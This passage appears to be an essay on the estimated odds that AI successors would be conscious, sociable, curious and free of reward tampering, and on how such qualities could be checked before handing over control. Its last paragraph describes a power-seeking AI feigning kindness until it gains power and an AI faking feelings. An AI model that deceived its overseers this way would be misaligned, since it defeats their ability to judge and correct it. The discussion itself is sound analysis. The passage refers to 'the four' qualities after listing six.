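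The more criteria a successor must meet, the less likely success is. An essayist on LessWrong estimated the chance that successors built by something like current methods would have six good qualities: being conscious, existing alongside others of their kind, caring about them, getting bored, learning actively and not tampering with their own rewards. He multiplied his six guesses, got 46%, and lowered this to about a third to allow for qualities he had left out. A reader objected that multiplying is right only if the six are independent, which they probably aren't, since a mind that gets bored is also likely to be curious. Given his guesses, the chance of all six could be anywhere from 29% to 80%, depending on how strongly the qualities are correlated.

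Another reader pointed out that an AI could have all six qualities and still be a paperclip maximizer that was conscious and sociable and enjoyed learning better ways to make paperclips. A future of such AIs would be much better than a universe of unconscious machines, because they would have company and interesting work. Whether that future reached 0.9 would depend on how much weight an idealization gives to the purpose of the work.

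Somebody has to check these qualities before handing over control. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has them, and one that wanted power would have good reason to act kindly until it had some. Christiano's simulated people avoid this problem only because they don't know anyone is watching. Open-ended growth is the easiest of the four to verify, since an AI that keeps making discoveries can show them to us, but it adds the least by itself.
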